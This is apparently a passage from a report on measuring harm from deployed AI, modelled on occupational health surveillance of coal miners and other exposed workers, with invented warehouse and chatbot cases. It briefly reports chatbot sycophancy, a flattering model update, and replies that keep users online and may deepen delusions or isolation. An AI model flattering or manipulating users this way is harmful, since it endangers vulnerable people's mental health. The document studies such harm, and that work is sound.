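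The Kentucky radiologist's cases give a better idea of the gap. Of his 60 patients, 56 lived in Kentucky. Over roughly five years, the programme had found only 19 cases among Kentucky residents, and 99 in the whole country. Blackley, Crum and colleagues note that only 17% of Kentucky's miners took part in the programme from 2011 to 2016.

A survey by the broadcaster NPR found 962 severe cases at 11 clinics, about ten times the programme's national count. Central Florida Public Media's *Black Lung Study* (2018) gives two reasons to be cautious about that comparison. Layoffs had prompted miners who had put off being checked for years to go to the clinics. Two clinics had also diagnosed one of the men NPR interviewed, so adding up the clinics' totals could have counted him twice.

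Record linkage avoids that error and measures the gap directly. Almberg, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Linking Compensation and Health Surveillance Data Sets to Improve Knowledge*, used social security numbers to match the programme's participants with 37,548 miners who were the subject of federal black lung claims between 2000 and 2013. Of these miners, 39% had never taken part in the programme. Some had done most of their mining before it began in 1970. Those who did take part also tended to stop too early. Among miners whom the programme had X-rayed more than once, the median age at the last X-ray was 41, while living claimants first applied for benefits at an average age of about 59.

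Not all of the 39% are severe cases, and a claim does not prove disease. Still, the linkage let the researchers quantify what had been only a suspicion about missing miners, without examining anyone.

### Chatbots in Danish psychiatric records

No health service routinely examines chatbot users, so most of the evidence about them comes from harm that somebody happened to notice. A study from Aarhus University in Denmark is one of the larger attempts to collect this evidence. The researchers searched more than 10 million clinical notes on 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings that ChatGPT suggested.

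The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them all and judged that chatbot use may have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients whose use seemed constructive, for example because it eased their loneliness or helped them understand their symptoms.

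The 38 are 0.07% of all the patients and 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot, but neither figure is the share of chatbot users who came to harm. The 53,974 patients include an unknown number who had never used a chatbot. The 126 are those whose use a clinician thought worth recording, and clinicians are more likely to record alarming use than ordinary use. Staff did not question patients systematically, so many harmed users could be missing from the count. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Østergaard also thinks that growing awareness among staff accounts for part of the rise in such notes over time.

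The notes do not prove that chatbots caused the harm either. Heavy use may be a result of the illness, and the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without a chatbot. The researchers say this clearly, but the AI-generated explanation in OECD's incident monitor presents the chatbots as having directly led to the patients' decline.

Psychiatric services could greatly improve this kind of evidence by asking every new patient the same few questions about chatbot use. They would then know how many of their patients use chatbots and could compare users with non-users. They can't do this if they record chatbot use only when it worries someone.

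### What providers can count

A provider can search conversations for signs of harm without waiting for a doctor to report it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives estimates of this kind. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and the same share showed signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million in each of the other two categories. OpenAI called the estimates rough and said the categories overlap,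 so adding them up would count some people more than once.

The 0.07% matches the Danish figure only by coincidence. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years, while the 0.07% is a share of all ChatGPT users in a week.

OpenAI's estimates have a denominator, which the incident databases lack. But the estimates describe text, and nobody examined the people who wrote it. The search might flag a novelist's psychotic narrator, and it would miss a seriously ill user who only asks for help with homework.

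A weekly figure is also little help in learning how people fare over time. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the total for a year would be 560,000, but if they were different people each week, it would be 29 million. The first pattern would suggest long illnesses, and the second would suggest brief episodes or false alarms. OpenAI could find out which is closer to the truth by following accounts from week to week, and could publish the answer without naming anyone.

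A year later OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. At about the same time, the alerts meant to warn parents about a suicidal teenager failed in tests, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Human review has limits too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to find.

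A provider doesn't learn how a user is doing by recording that the chatbot recommended a crisis line. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line, though chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing.

### Reading the logs of people who came to harm

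Researchers outside the companies have begun to study complete conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used 28 codes to classify 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Researchers can use such logs to trace how a delusion grows from one exchange to the next, but they can't use these to estimate how often this happens or whether unharmed users have similar conversations, because the study included only people who reported harm.

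Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and researchers at Stanford planned to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes one patient who came to believe that a chatbot could help her reach her dead brother. She had never been psychotic before, but she had slept little for days and was taking prescribed stimulants. The psychiatrists do not know whether heavy chatbot use is a symptom of psychosis, a cause, or something that makes an existing tendency worse. Dated treatment records could at least show whether the heavy use or the psychosis came first. UCSF (2026) announced in January that the study would start later that year.

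Both studies begin with people who are already ill, whereas a cohort study would follow healthy users to see who falls ill. Zuromski and colleagues reported in August 2026 that no such research had examined how chatbot use affects young people's risk of suicide, their willingness to seek help or their use of treatment. The nearest equivalent for adults is probably a 2025 experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. That may be long enough to detect a change in loneliness, but not the effects of a habit that lasts for years.

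### Following the system instead of the person

Some schemes look like medical follow-up but monitor only the AI. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After patient 500, the physician checks a weekly sample.

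This is a sensible way to catch common errors. If 1% of the prescriptions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 500 would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. For an error that affects one patient in 1,000, that chance would be about 61%, and by then the reviews would already have become less frequent. A new version of the software could make new errors, so the count should arguably restart after each major update.

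However, a physician who confirms that a cream was a reasonable choice does not learn from the prescription whether it cleared the patient's skin or burned it. To find out, someone would have to contact the patients, perhaps after four weeks and again after three months. Reviewing the prescriptions would correspond to checking the ventilation in a mine.

Evaluations with simulated users have the same limit, because simulated users have no later lives and so can't show whether a conversation harms someone later. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation, published tests of 77 versions of AI systems in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in a mental health crisis. The newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. Developers can use such results to fix a model before it hurts anyone,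 which they can't do with a registry.

### The harm of testing everyone

The thyroid screening after the Fukushima nuclear accident is a warning against examining everybody to make up for how much passive reporting misses. From October 2011 the prefecture offered ultrasound scans to about 368,000 people who had been 18 or younger at the time of the accident. Around 300,000 took part in the first round. Nearly half of them had small cysts or nodules that needed no treatment, and 116 had confirmed or suspected cancer, roughly 30 times the number expected from national cancer statistics.

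Tsuda, Tokinobu and colleagues blamed radiation, arguing in *Thyroid Cancer Detection by Ultrasound Among Residents Ages 18 Years and Younger in Fukushima* (2016) that screening could not explain such a large excess. But the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation concluded in 2021 that the doses had been too low to cause so many cancers, and attributed the increase to very sensitive scans. Many small thyroid cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, but one found in a child is hard to leave untreated. Most of the 116 had surgery, after which some patients need hormone tablets for life.

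In 2018 an expert group convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer recommended against screening whole populations for thyroid disease after a nuclear accident. It suggested considering long-term monitoring only for people who had received higher doses when young. Queensland's stonemasons were a comparable high-risk group. Their exposure was heavy, a quarter of them had a serious disease, and a diagnosis gave them a reason to stop working in the dust.

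The equivalent of the thyroid scan in Case A would be an MRI of every picker's shoulders. *Abnormal Findings on Magnetic Resonance Images of Asymptomatic Shoulders* (Sher, Uribe and colleagues, 1995) reports torn tendons in about a third of 96 volunteers without symptoms. If the employer scanned all 20,000 workers, it could frighten thousands of people whose shoulders worked well, and some might have operations they didn't need.

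In Case B, the invented companion chatbot, the equivalent would be a program that searches every conversation for signs of psychosis. Suppose OpenAI's 0.07% applied to the 5 million users, so that 3,500 were ill. A program that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would identify 3,150 people correctly and about 50,000 by mistake. Only one flag in 17 would be right. If each flag led to an alert, thousands of families could be frightened because someone had written a short story.

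### Schedules for the two cases

The schedules below are proposals for the two invented cases. They use cheap, harmless questions for most people and reserve examinations for those most likely to benefit.

| | Case A: warehouse system | Case B: companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who | All 20,000 workers, and those who leave | 10,000 volunteers from a random sample of new users |
| Baseline | Questionnaire and simple shoulder examination before the first shift | Questionnaire on mood, sleep, loneliness and past illness before the first conversation |
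| Early checks | Questionnaire after three months | Questionnaire after two weeks, then every four weeks for six months |
| Later checks | Questionnaire every year, examination every two years | Questionnaire every three months until the end of the second year |
| Extra checks | When several cases appear at one site or targets rise sharply | In the week after a major model update |
| Definition of a case | Pain on most days for a month, with less strength or movement than at baseline | Marked worsening since baseline, confirmed promptly by a clinician |
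| Other sources | Injury records, sick leave, compensation claims | Medical records, with consent |
| After leaving | After six months, then every two years for ten years | Same schedule after the account closes, until the two years end |

Case A includes a check at three months because some workers leave within a year. Examinations include tests of strength and range of movement, which a physiotherapist can do in minutes. Only workers with symptoms or a clear decline would go for scans. Workers who started before the registry opened have no true baseline, so researchers should analyse them separately from new starters. When one picker becomes a case, the clinic should invite everyone on the same shifts and targets for examination, as California's investigators did at the first man's workplace.

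Case B needs shorter intervals because a crisis can develop within weeks. The extra questionnaire would catch a short-lived problem like the April 2025 ChatGPT update. The clinician should also interview a random sample of volunteers whose answers look normal, to estimate how many cases the questionnaire misses. The chat logs should record exposure, but they should not be the main evidence of harm, because a user who stops writing might have recovered, switched to another product or died.

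Ten thousand volunteers are enough to study sleep or loneliness, but too few to detect rare harm. If none of them developed psychosis in a year, a standard statistical rule for zero cases would still allow a true rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. Among 5 million users, that would be 1,500 people. Hospitals would be more likely to find them if staff asked every new psychiatric patient about chatbots.

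## Telling whether the deployment caused the harm

Suppose the follow-up in Case A, the invented warehouse system, finds lasting shoulder trouble in 9% of pickers. Some of them would have had it under a human supervisor too. To estimate how many, researchers must compare the pickers with people who resemble them in everything that affects shoulders except the software. Such people are hard to find, even in studies of a hazard as well understood as coal dust.

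### Three measures

Person-years are the total time researchers observe the members of a cohort. If they follow one picker for five years, another for three and another for six months, the total is 8.5 person-years. Dividing the new cases by the person-years gives the incidence rate, so 12 new cases in 4,000 person-years is a rate of 3 per 1,000 person-years. Everyone has to be free of the condition at the start, according to a handout from the University of North Carolina (UNC, 2023).

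Person-years work well as a measure when workers come and go. But 4,000 people followed for one year contribute as many person-years as 200 people followed for 20 years, and only the 20-year study could reveal a disease that takes 15 years to appear. *Mortality of an extended follow-up of British coal workers* (2008) covers almost 18,000 men followed for up to 47 years, a total of over 516,000 person-years.

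The prevalence ratio compares how common a condition is in two groups at one time. If 60 of 1,000 pickers with high targets have a bad shoulder, and 40 of 1,000 with low targets do, the ratio is 6% ÷ 4% = 1.5.

The standardised mortality ratio (SMR) is the number of deaths in a cohort divided by the number expected if its members had died at the same rate as people of the same age and sex in the general population. If 3 in 1,000 of those people die each year in their forties and 8 in 1,000 in their fifties, a cohort with 10,000 person-years in its forties and 5,000 in its fifties would be expected to have 70 deaths, 30 in its forties and 40 in its fifties.

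Expected deaths = (10,000 × 0.003) + (5,000 × 0.008) = 30 + 40 = 70

If 70 deaths were expected and 84 members died, the standardized mortality ratio (SMR) is 84 ÷ 70 = 1.2, or 20% more deaths than expected. Many researchers multiply the ratio by 100 and report it as 120.

The two conventions are easy to confuse. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on international studies of prevalence* lists SMRs for pneumoconiosis of 308 and 79.7 from two follow-ups of the same group of American miners. The 308 means about three times the expected deaths, in a category that also included other respiratory diseases. The 79.7, reported in *Respiratory disease mortality among US coal miners* (Graber, Stayner and colleagues, 2014), means almost 80 times the expected deaths from pneumoconiosis alone. A reader who assumed both figures used the same convention could mistake the difference for a large improvement.

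### The healthy worker effect

Workers are healthier on average than the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job. Comparing the two groups can therefore make a dangerous job look safe. Researchers have known of this healthy worker effect since 1885, according to *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*.

*Mortality Among U.S. Underground Coal Miners* (Attfield and Kuempel, 2008) followed 8,899 men who were working in 31 mines when doctors examined them between 1969 and 1971. By then they had spent an average of 21 years in mining. In the first five years of follow-up the SMR was 81, so about a fifth fewer of them died than expected. That result alone might have suggested that coal mining was good for men's health. But the SMR rose to 95 in the next period and reached 113 by the end of 1993. The SMR for the whole period was only 103 because the low early figures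 offset the high later ones.

The effect is even larger in some occupations. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, linked South Korea's radiation dose registry to death records for 93,918 doctors, technologists, nurses and other staff who work with medical X-rays. The SMR was 0.44 for men and 0.53 for women. Radiation cannot explain death rates this low, so the explanation must be who gets these jobs and how they live.

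Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing workers with other workers, but they still face the healthy worker survivor effect, which arises because people who feel ill are more likely to quit. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* describes how the workers least susceptible to a hazard stay longest and so build up the highest exposure. When researchers compare high and low exposure, they are then comparing the least susceptible workers with people who left early, and the hazard looks milder than it is.

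Ordinary regression can't easily correct for this bias, because earlier exposure can cause workers to leave a job, and leaving prevents later exposure. Lee and colleagues therefore used g-estimation. For each possible size of the radiation effect, this method calculates how long each worker would have lived without the exposure. The best estimate is the size at which, among similar workers, these calculated lifetimes are unrelated to the workers' later exposure.

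Men with a cumulative dose above one millisievert died at 1.26 times the rate of men with lower doses when the analysis used ordinary regression, and at 2.55 times the rate when it used g-estimation. For women, the ratio fell from 2.12 with regression to 0.72 with g-estimation, but the uncertainty range for the latter, 0.40 to 3.69, includes both much lower and much higher death rates.

The men's figure is hard to attribute to radiation. One millisievert is a fiftieth of what a Canadian nuclear worker is allowed to receive in a single year, and so small a dose seems very unlikely to more than double the death rate. The study does show how much the answer can depend on the way people who leave are treated in the analysis. Park, Yuk and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, a review of studies of medical radiation workers, likewise warn that bias can easily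 distort the estimate when the true effect is small.

### Dusty jobs in coal mines

In October 2026 Myers and colleagues published an analysis comparing miners with other miners. They used the most recent examination of each working miner who had attended the federal programme since 1991, when it began to collect detailed job histories. They excluded anyone who had worked in surface mines. Of the remaining 30,319 underground miners, 1,447 had black lung.

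Of the 7,871 workers who had ever operated a continuous miner (the coal-cutting machine), 663 (8.4%) had black lung. Of the 22,448 who had never operated one, 784 (3.5%) had it. The prevalence ratio is 2.4.

This ratio could be high just because the operators had worked underground longer. Myers and colleagues used a regression model that in effect compares miners with the same number of years underground. This reduced the ratio to 1.8, so longer careers explain only part of the difference.

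| Job ever held | Black lung, held the job | Black lung, never held it | Ratio before adjustment | Ratio after adjustment | Severe form, ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous miner operator | 8.4% | 3.5% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Roof bolter | 5.9% | 3.9% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Shuttle car operator | 5.2% | 4.6% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labourer | 3.9% | 5.2% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
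| Conveyor belt worker | 4.1% | 4.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The ratio of 3.0 for the severe form has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.3 to 4.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The pattern also fits dust measurements, which show that cutting coal and drilling into the roof are among the dustiest jobs underground.

The prevalence of black lung among miners varies even more by region than by job. In Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia, 14.3% of continuous miner operators had the disease, compared with 2.3% of operators elsewhere in the country. Labourers in those three states had a prevalence of 7.0%, about three times that of operators elsewhere.

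The regional gap alone cannot explain why operators have more disease. Even if more of them work in the three states, they had higher rates of black lung than other miners both there and elsewhere. By the published counts, 14.3% of operators in the three states had black lung, compared with 6.1% of other miners. Elsewhere, the figures were 2.3% and 1.3%.

Some of the regional ratios are much less certain than they look. Labourers in the three states had 19 times as much severe disease as labourers elsewhere, but the confidence interval runs from 4.7 to 78.4. Only two labourers outside the region had the severe form, so one case more or fewer would have changed the ratio greatly.

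### What working volunteers cannot reveal

Myers and colleagues compared labourers with all miners who had never been labourers, many of whom had cut coal or bolted roofs. The ratio of 0.7 for labourers in the table therefore doesn't mean that the work protects the lungs, since a job can look safe just because the comparison group had more harmful jobs.

The job categories are also crude. A man who operated the cutting machine for one year counts the same as one who operated it for 30, and someone who has been both an operator and a roof bolter counts in both rows. The study had no dust measurements for individual miners. Myers and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as evidence that disease rises with dose. They did not adjust for age or sex.

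Faulty memory is probably a smaller problem here than in many studies. Miners fill in the work history form around the time of the examination, before they know the result, so most miners with new disease have no special reason to remember dusty jobs. Ordinary forgetting would usually make the jobs look more alike than they are.

A more serious difficulty is that prevalence depends on both how often people fall ill and how long they stay in the group. If miners with scarred lungs in one state keep working because there are no other jobs, and miners in another state retire early, the prevalence will differ even if the same number fall ill each year.

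Excluding retired miners also hides disease. *Comparative Respiratory Morbidity of Former and Current US Coal Miners*, by Halldin, Wolfe and Laney, compared former and current miners with at least ten years of mining. Black lung was 1.5 times as common in the former miners after adjusting for years worked, and abnormal lung function was about 2.3 times as common after also adjusting for smoking and body weight. Half of the former miners had last been exposed to the dust at least 14 years earlier. Disease may have progressed after they left, or illness may have made them leave. The former miners had volunteered to attend a mobile clinic, and those with symptoms may have been more likely to do so, which would exaggerate the gap.

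None of this casts much doubt on whether dust causes black lung, because pathologists have found the dust in the scarred lung tissue. An AI registry would have no such physical evidence, so it would depend far more on the quality of its comparisons.

### Distress as a cause of use

More than a billion people now use AI, and it may soon be impossible to find a comparable group who don't. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) cites an Australian survey in which 79% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion or assistant. The other 21% may be younger, have stricter parents or lack a phone of their own, and any of these could affect their mental health.

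The two invented cases also differ in who is exposed. A warehouse hires people fit enough to lift boxes, so comparing its workers with the general population would make the software look safer than it is. A companion chatbot, as in Case B, may attract people who are already lonely, so the same comparison could make it look more dangerous than it is.

This second problem is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Imagine 10,000 teenagers, 1,000 of them distressed, and a chatbot that does no harm at all. If 60% of the distressed teenagers use it heavily, compared with 20% of the others, the figures look like this:

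| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 600 | 400 |
| Not distressed | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Total | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| Share distressed | 25% | 5.3% |

Distress is almost five times as common among heavy users of a harmless product. A survey that asked everyone about mood and use on the same day could not distinguish this product from a chatbot that caused distress. The Danish study of psychiatric notes has the same weakness.

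The baseline questionnaire would help because researchers could compare teenagers who started out equally distressed. But use and distress may also increase each other. Hopkins and colleagues describe a possible loop in which a vulnerable user finds a chatbot that agrees with him, returns to it more often, sees less of other people and becomes more vulnerable. They cite an experiment in which 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, and users preferred the agreeable answers. The experiment makes the loop plausible but doesn't show that anyone became ill.

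In such a loop, distress in March is a result of use in February and a cause of use in April. Employment status posed the same difficulty in the Korean study, so g-estimation might work here too, given questionnaires every few weeks like those proposed for Case B. G-estimation would still fail if the questionnaires missed an important reason for heavier use. For example, a girl whose parents are separating may chat more and sleep less, and the analysis could wrongly attribute her lost sleep to the chatbot.

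Unlike exposure to silica, exposure to a chatbot also changes over time. A firm may replace the model within months, so the findings of a two-year study could apply to a product that no longer exists. Researchers would do better to study features that persist across versions, such as replies that urge the user to stay online. This is another reason to record the type of output as well as the version number.

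### Finding a fair comparison

Several study designs can reduce these problems. Most of the applications to AI below are proposals for the two invented cases.

**Comparing doses** needs no unexposed group. Attfield and Kuempel divided their miners into six groups by how much dust they had breathed before the follow-up began. The SMR for respiratory disease other than cancer rose from 115 in the lowest group to 280 in the highest. The general good health of miners can't easily explain this rise, and the share of smokers differed little between the groups.

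In Case A, comparing workers with high and low targets would be misleading if the software gave higher targets to stronger workers, so the employer should disclose the rule that sets the targets. The comparison is much fairer if the rule depends on how many orders come in and not on the worker's past speed. In Case B, people choose their own dose, so reverse causation remains possible.

**A staggered roll-out** creates a temporary unexposed group. The employer could install the software in half its warehouses this year and the other half next year, drawing lots for the order. Suppose shoulder trouble rises from 8% to 12% in the warehouses that start early and from 8% to 9% in those still waiting. The waiting warehouses show that a rise of one percentage point would have happened without the software, perhaps because of a busy year, so the software's estimated effect is the other three points.

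The order in which warehouses get the software is drawn by lot because managers might otherwise start with their best or worst sites. The comparison ends when the last warehouse gets the software, so it can't detect harm that takes five years to appear. If all 20,000 workers already use the system, it is too late to stagger the original installation, but the employer could still stagger the next major update.

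Version changes are useful for judging cause because users don't choose them. When OpenAI released the more flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, people received it whether or not they were already unhappy. A registry with regular questionnaires could have compared users' answers from the weeks before and after the release. But exams, holidays or a frightening news story can fall in the same week as an update, and a version that lasts seven days provides little evidence about slow harm. A firm could separate an update's effects from those of other events by releasing each update to a random half of its users a few weeks early.

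*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes before-and-after tests for medical AI that makes predictions. A hospital would decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy it could tolerate, then test whether the actual drop was larger. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The proposed tests measure the model's performance, so they could miss harm to users, such as a chatbot making people lonelier even as its accuracy improves.

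**People can also serve as their own controls.** Researchers would compare a user's mood after weeks of heavy use with the same user's mood after light weeks. Childhood, genes and personality can't explain a difference, because they are the same in both, but a separation or job loss between the two periods could. The method suits brief effects such as poor sleep. It doesn't work for lasting damage such as a worn shoulder, which remains after a week of light work.

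Randomised trials give the clearest answer, but only about what they assign at random. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a text chatbot, a neutral voice chatbot or an engaging voice chatbot for four weeks. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, whichever version they had. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this finding is open to reverse causation, as survey findings are. Hopkins and colleagues correctly say that it does not establish that the chatbot caused the loneliness.

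It would be unethical to assign teenagers to months of a product suspected of harming them, but a firm could randomly give some users a version with fewer appeals to stay online, or one that suggests a break after midnight. If those users slept better than the rest, the original design was probably part of the problem. In Case A, the employer could draw lots to decide which teams get a lower maximum target first. Such trials test both a cause and a remedy, so they are the best choice when the harm appears within months.

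### How many people it takes

Even a perfectly fair comparison can miss a real harm if it includes too few people. Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For a rare event, the person-years needed in each of two equal groups are approximately

T = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

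Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates in the unexposed and exposed groups. The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power.

Suppose 30 people per 100,000 normally have a first psychotic episode each year, and the exposure raises this by half, to 45. Both rates are assumptions.

T = 7.84 × (0.00030 + 0.00045) / 0.00015² ≈ 261,000 person-years

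With 10,000 workers in each group, Case A would need 26 years of follow-up. After two years, the employer could expect six cases among the unexposed workers and nine among the exposed, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. If the employer then announced that the study had found no significant effect, that would be true, but it would be almost no evidence that the exposure was safe.

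In Case B, the firm has enough users to compare two groups of 261,000 people for a single year, about a tenth of its 5 million users in total. It could not interview that many people, so it would have to find cases of harm through linked hospital records, but most users have not given their names.

Common outcomes need far fewer people. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares affected, the number required in each group is

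n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise in lasting shoulder pain from 10% to 12%, also assumed figures, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800 people

This would be easy in Case A if workers could be assigned individually. A trial of 981 people split into two equal groups would be too small, because it would reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 16% or more.

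The unadjusted prevalence of black lung was 8.4% among coal miners who operated continuous mining machines and 3.5% among other miners. To detect that difference, researchers would need about 360 people in each group. For the severe form of the disease, they would need about 1,100 in each. These modest numbers are enough because the effect is so large, and we can't assume that AI systems will have effects that size.

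Staggered roll-outs need more people than the formula suggests, because workers in one warehouse share a manager, a building and a workload. The usual correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each warehouse and ρ measures how alike they are. With 1,000 workers per warehouse and an assumed ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is about 11, and the 3,800 people become 42,000 on each side, more than the employer has. If the employer instead drew lots among teams of 20, the multiplier would be only 1.19, and about 4,600 people on each side would be enough. Comparing each warehouse with its own past would also reduce the number.

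As the burn pit registry showed, a larger sample does not remove bias. Testing many outcomes also creates false alarms. If a registry tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, on average one will appear to show harm even if the system harms nobody.

### When one group files too many reports

Reports of harm can't show how often harm occurs, but they can sometimes show that one group is faring worse than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this. Three of the four researchers later proposed aggregated individual reporting, the scheme that pools complaints about a single AI system.

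The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the exposed people. Suppose teenagers make up 10% of the users in Case B but account for 25% of the reports. They appear 2.5 times as often as expected, but they might simply report more readily. If each harmful experience leads to at most b times as many reports among teenagers as among users in general, then

relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of exposed people) ÷ b

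With b = 1.25, the teenagers' risk is at least 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2 times the average. The value of b is a judgment and cannot be calculated from the reports alone.

The test depends on its denominator, the share of people who are exposed. If many teenagers enter false birth dates and actually make up 20% of users, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the guaranteed relative risk falls to 1, so the apparent excess disappears even though the reports haven't changed. The AI Incident Database has no denominator, so the test couldn't be run on its data.

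Reports arrive one at a time, and someone who checks for an excess after each report will eventually find an excess by chance. One method Dai and colleagues tried limits this risk by treating the test as a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the group will file more than a tolerated share of the reports. The gambler gains when a report comes from that group and loses when it doesn't. If the group's true share is within the tolerated limit, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 290 dollars is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups and an alarm at 290 dollars, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however often someone checks.

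Dai and colleagues applied this to reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the number of vaccinated people from government data and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Studies later established that young men were the most affected group. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. Someone monitoring at the time would have needed an earlier clue, such as doctors' descriptions of individual cases.

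They also simulated complaints from people whom American lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019, to find groups whose members were often refused despite healthy finances. With the limit at 1.2 times the expected share, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports if applicants with healthy finances were most likely to complain. If those with poor finances were most likely to complain, it took an average of 403, but the groups it found were on average slightly less wronged. With the limit at 1.8 times, the averages were about 16,400 and 4,600 reports. A faster alarm is therefore not necessarily better, and reports that have little to do with the harm can trigger an alarm.

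The method works best where someone already has a list of exposed people. In Case A, payroll records would show that the night shift makes up, say, 15% of the workforce, so the shift would stand out if it filed much more than 15% of the complaints. But if the software harmed every shift equally, each would file its expected share, and the test would miss the harm however many workers were hurt.

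## Deciding who may see the records

All these comparisons require records of people's work and health, and Case B, the invented companion chatbot, also requires records of their private conversations. Workers in Case A, the invented warehouse system, may want their union to see how hard the software makes them work and a doctor to see what the work has done to their shoulders, without their manager seeing any of the medical information. Occupational health comes close to this arrangement by letting different people see the records of exposure and the records of illness.

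### Who sees what at work

The main American rule is OSHA's *Access to employee exposure and medical records* (29 CFR 1910.1020), which applies to employers in general industry, construction and the maritime trades. Exposure records include dust measurements. Medical records are those that a doctor, nurse or other health worker makes or keeps about a worker's health, including questionnaires and X-rays. The rule also covers analyses, meaning statistics compiled from these records.

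Workers can see all of these, even after they leave the job. If nobody measured a worker's own exposure, she can ask for the measurements of colleagues who did similar work. Within 15 working days, the employer must either provide the record or explain the delay and say when it will be available. The one exception is that a company doctor can refuse to show a worker the part of her file about a terminal illness or a psychiatric condition if the doctor believes reading it would harm her. The employer must still give that part to a representative she has authorised, even if it knows the representative will pass it on to her.

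A recognised union can read exposure records without asking each worker if it states in writing which records it wants and why it needs them for occupational health. It needs a worker's signed consent to see her medical file, and that consent lapses after a year at most. OSHA's representatives can see all the records, but when they use a written access order to obtain medical information with names attached, the employer must display the order for at least 15 working days.

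The access rule does not itself stop an employer from reading medical files, but the silica standards do much more to limit this. Under those standards, the employer must tell the examining doctor about the worker's duties, dust exposure and respirator, but receives very little information back.

| | Exposure records | Medical records | Group analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Own, or those of similar jobs | Own | Yes, without names |
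| Employer | Yes | Under the silica standards, only the date, confirmation that the examination met the standard, and limits on respirator use, unless the worker agrees to more | Yes |
| Examining doctor | Yes, from the employer | Yes | No specific right |
| Union | Yes, with a written reason | With the worker's written consent | Yes, without names |
| OSHA | Yes | Yes, with an access order if they carry names | Yes |

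Employers must keep exposure records for at least 30 years, and medical records for the length of the job plus 30 years. But if someone works for less than a year, the employer can give her the medical file when she leaves and keep no copy. A warehouse picker who quits after eight months with a sore shoulder could then have the only copy of her baseline examination. If she lost it, nobody could show that her shoulder was healthy when she started.

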